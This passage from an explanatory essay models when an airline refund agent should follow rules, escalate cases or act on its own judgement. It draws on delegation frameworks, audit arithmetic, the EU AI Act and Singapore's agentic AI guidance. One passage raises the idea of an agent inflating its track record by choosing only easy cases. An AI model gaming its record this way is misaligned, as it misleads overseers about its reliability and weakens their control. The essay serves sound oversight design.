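If 5% of cases are exceptions, the false-alarm rate has to be below one nineteenth of the rate at which the agent spots exceptions. For an agent that spots 60% of them, the limit is 3.2% of ordinary cases, and this agent raises false alarms in 5%. That would be too many even if it spotted 90% of exceptions.

Escalation prevents about 31 errors with 78 reviews, or two for every five cases a person reads. The audit takes about 92 reviews to find four errors, or one for every 24 cases. A supervisor with limited time should therefore review escalated cases before auditing the rest.

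Rules can replace some of these reviews. If 20 of the 50 exceptions are missed ferries, the airline can add a rule for them to the policy. Assuming the agent handles the new rule as well as the old one, errors fall from 38 to about 30 and reviews from 78 to 67. The remaining exceptions may all be different, in which case only a person can deal with them.

Only the audit shows the airline how many exceptions the agent missed, whereas escalated cases show how many of its escalations were justified. On an average day, the audit finds two missed exceptions among 92 cases, which is consistent with anywhere from 2 to 70 among all the cases the agent kept that day. At that rate, 30 days of audits find 60 in about 2,770 cases, which narrows the range to between 15 and 25 a day. The audit also shows which kinds of exception the agent keeps missing, so the airline knows what to add to the rule.

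An audit, in turn, depends on a precise rule. If the policy allows refunds for a "significant" change, a supervisor may disagree with the agent's refund for a forty-minute change but can't call it a violation. A threshold of "three hours or more" gives both the agent and the supervisor the same test.

Of the 38 remaining errors, 20 are missed exceptions. The other 18 may need no review if they are slips in the payment form that an automatic check of the amount can catch.

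### When nobody can undo the harm

The example has counted every error equally, but some do much more damage than others. If a missed exception costs \(m\) and a wrongful departure from the rule costs \(w\), the condition for discretion becomes

\[
f<\frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{m}{w}\cdot d.
\]

For this agent, discretion is better than a strict rule once missing an exception is about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly departing from the rule. If refusing to rebook a passenger means she misses a funeral, while a needless rebooking leaves the airline with an empty seat, the agent should act on what it sees when no person is available. The case for discretion is weaker if departing from the rule is the irreversible step, such as cancelling a booking on a full flight.

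Irreversible harm also changes how the airline should use its staff. Suppose a review costs $2 of a clerk's time. A reversible mistake costs $20 if nobody finds it and nothing if an auditor does. An irreversible mistake costs $100.

| Arrangement | Daily cost if mistakes can be corrected | Daily cost if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always follows the rule | $1,380 | $6,900 |
| The agent acts on the exceptions it sees | $1,710 | $8,560 |
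| The agent escalates the exceptions it sees | $920 | $3,960 |
| The same, with a 10% audit | $1,020 | $4,140 |
| A person decides every case first | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Escalation is cheapest when mistakes can be corrected, and having a person decide every case is cheapest when they can't. Which of the two is cheaper changes at a cost of about $48 per mistake. The audit costs about $184 a day, but the errors it corrects save only $76 when mistakes are correctable and nothing when they aren't, so the airline can justify the audit only by the information it provides.

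The last row assumes that the reviewer catches every error. Clerks approving the agent's drafts would have to catch about 72% of the errors for universal approval to beat escalation when each mistake costs $100. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer, letting through most of the dangerous commands they saw.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework in which reversibility plays a central part. If the effects of a failed task can be undone, the system can reassign it automatically. If the task is important and irreversible, a failure should stop the work or bring in a person. The paper classes actions such as financial trades, deleting databases and emailing outsiders as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. Under this framework, an airline's agent could redraft a refund message by itself but should not retry a payment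 whose first attempt may have gone through.

### Widening discretion in stages

An agent that needs close control at first may deserve more freedom later, at least for some kinds of case. In the model of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, handing an agent every possible decision requires total trust and, if its values may differ from the principal's, near-perfect agreement on values. But delegating in a particular context requires only that the agent do better than the principal on average over the problems likely to arise.

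The model makes this precise for decisions to accept or reject a gamble. Let \(\pi(\omega)\) be the principal's probability that the state of the world is \(\omega\), \(g_\omega\) what gamble \(g\) would pay the principal in that state, and \(\mu\) the distribution of gambles that may come up. A decision rule \(D\) makes an error when it accepts a gamble that loses or rejects one that wins. Its expected loss is

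\[
L_\mu(D)=\sum_\omega \pi(\omega)\int_{\text{errors of }D\text{ in }\omega}|g_\omega|\,d\mu(g).
\]

If both parties would face the same problems, the principal should delegate when the agent's expected loss is no higher than its own.

In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The average is 2, so she opens it. Bob, the agent, learns one amount that the box does not contain, but he values every payoff either 4 too high or 3 too low, with equal probability. Alice's errors lose her 1.67 on average and Bob's would lose her 1.75, so she should narrowly prefer to decide for herself. If Bob valued the payoffs correctly, his errors would lose her 1.33 and she should delegate. Bob's better information therefore justifies delegation only if his valuation errors are small enough.

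The model assumes that both parties are Bayesian expected-utility maximisers, who update their beliefs by the laws of probability and choose the option with the best average result. The paper acknowledges that AI systems based on neural networks may not fit this description, and an agent that types 420 for 42 does not. But the expected loss depends only on which decisions are right and how much loss the wrong ones cause, so an airline can estimate it from checked decisions without knowing what the agent believes or wants.

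Suppose the airline will risk an average of 50 cents per case, and a wrong payment can cost no more than the agent's payment cap \(c\). By the rule of three, the error rate after \(n\) clean audited cases is probably below \(3/n\), so the cap should satisfy

\[
c\cdot\frac{3}{n}\le 0.50,\quad\text{which means}\quad c\le\frac{n}{6}.
\]

A clean record of 300 cases supports a cap of $50, and one of 3,000 cases supports a cap of $500. An agent whose error rate stays at 2% will not build up such a record, so its cap should stay near $25 however long it works.

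Tomašev and colleagues call a similar arrangement graduated authority. Less trusted agents face caps on transactions and mandatory oversight, while agents with a good reputation work with minimal intervention. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but in high-stakes fields it receives access for a single task and loses it when the task ends. Agents gain authority slowly, but if an agent's reputation drops suddenly, an automatic "circuit breaker" cancels its permissions at once.

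The framework also allows delegation only when the result can be verified. If a task is too subjective or expensive to check, the principal should divide it until the parts can be checked. "Resolve the complaint" would have to be divided into checkable tasks such as "calculate the taxes on this fare." Tomašev and colleagues accept that this procedure adds overhead, and would let short, low-stakes and predictable tasks skip it. Their framework is a proposal, written largely for future markets in which agents hire one another, and has not been tested in a setting like a refund desk.

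*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, by the information systems researcher Jonny Holmström (2026), proposes a version for a single company. His "delegation contract" is an internal record of what an agent may do, what evidence it needs, when it must escalate, and what would lead the company to review its authority. He illustrates it with a billing support desk. The delegation model in the earlier sections came from a different Holmström, the economist Bengt Holmström.

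At the lowest of three tiers, the agent drafts a reply about an invoice and a person sends it. At the second, the agent sends a standard reply itself, but only if the ledger entry matches, the company has approved the wording and nothing triggers an escalation. At the third, it closes a narrow class of routine cases without prior approval, but it still can't waive a charge. Each move up requires a new decision and evidence from that workflow. A new review follows any incident, any change in how often staff override the agent, and any new model, prompt, billing policy or connection to another system.

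Software can test for some of Jonny Holmström's escalation triggers, such as a missing ledger match, but others, such as a claim of hardship, depend on the agent noticing them. This difference matters a great deal when the agent has weak judgment. If software could recognise 25 of the 50 exceptions in the example without false alarms, and the agent spotted 60% of the rest, errors would fall from 38 to 28 and there would be ten more reviews.

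### Whether past success carries over

The main objection to widening discretion this way is that a good record on one kind of case may be weak evidence of how an agent will do on the next. Jonny Holmström bases his argument on a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants access to GPT-4. With it, the consultants worked faster and better on tasks within the model's abilities, but gave fewer correct answers on a similar-looking task outside them. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the boundary of what models can do has moved, but it may still be hard to tell from success on one task whether a similar one lies beyond that boundary.

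At the refund desk, 3,000 correct payments of $20 are poor evidence that an agent can handle $500 refunds, which may involve several passengers, partly used tickets and exchange rates. An agent that could choose its own work could also inflate its record by taking only easy cases. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest separate credentials for separate skills instead of one overall score. An airline can also test the agent on large refunds before letting it decide them, by having it draft decisions while clerks decide the same cases independently.

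An agent with a good record can make many more errors when the mix of cases changes, even if its abilities stay the same. On a stormy day, 300 of the 1,000 requests might be exceptions. If the agent recognizes exceptions and raises false alarms at the same rates as before, even the best arrangement leaves 133 errors instead of 38 and sends 215 cases to a person instead of 78. The ranking of the other two arrangements reverses, with 314 errors from following the rule strictly and about 168 from letting the agent act on the exceptions it sees. An airline could therefore keep a second set of instructions for days when its clerks can't handle the escalations.

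Delegation can change the mix of problems. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach* defines an agent's reach as the set of problems it can take on, and allows the agent to face a different distribution of problems from the principal. This can benefit the principal. In another example with boxes, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can also open two boxes that she can't, and both contain only gains. The average payoff rises from 0.67 to 1.9, though Bob decides no better than she does. An agent that answers at night and in a dozen languages may likewise reach passengers with simple, valid claims who would otherwise have given up. But if passengers learn that mentioning a funeral gets a refund, the agent will meet many more false claims than the clerks did, and its record from the first month will overstate how well it handles them.

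Jonny Holmström warns that as an organisation comes to rely on an agent, the threshold for escalating a case tends to rise and staff tend to lose expertise. The arithmetic for the refund desk assumed that a person decides every escalated case correctly, but a clerk who hasn't calculated an ordinary refund for a year may make mistakes.

### Two official designs

The European Union's AI Act uses rules, escalation and audit for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the firm that builds such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to follow the builder's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system's performance,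 and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

The instructions set limits in advance, the overseer can step in while the system runs, and the logs allow a later audit. At 1,000 cases a day, six months of logs would hold about 180,000 cases, far more than any of the audits above require. Neither article sets the share of cases someone must review or the share of errors the reviewer must catch. Article 14 lets a person intervene but does not require the system to ask for help. In the thousand-case example, the 20 exceptions the agent misses look like ordinary refunds to the overseer.

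These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products such as machinery.

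An ordinary refund agent is not on the list of high-risk uses, though an agent that screened the airline's job applicants would be. The new product liability rules don't cover purely financial losses, so neither half of Shavell's combination covers a wrong refund. Passengers have to rely on contract and consumer law. The duty to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system does apply to the refund agent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendment did not defer this duty.

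Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and updated it in May. The framework is voluntary and covers any organisation that deploys AI agents. Organisations should first assess and limit the risk, partly by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools and autonomy. They should then make people accountable and require their approval at significant points, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the update added case studies and addressed automation bias, third-party agents and multi-agent systems.

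The EU's strictest duties depend mainly on the field in which a system works, so they don't apply to the refund agent even if it can empty an account. Singapore's framework is based on what an agent has the power to do, so it covers the refund agent, but an airline that ignores the guidance faces no penalty under it.

Singapore's framework also provides a way to escalate that does not depend on the agent's judgement. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should tell people who deal with an agent about its limits and give them a human contact. If half of the 20 passengers whose exceptions the agent missed asked for a person, the airline could correct ten more decisions a day, but it would still need an audit to find the overpayments.
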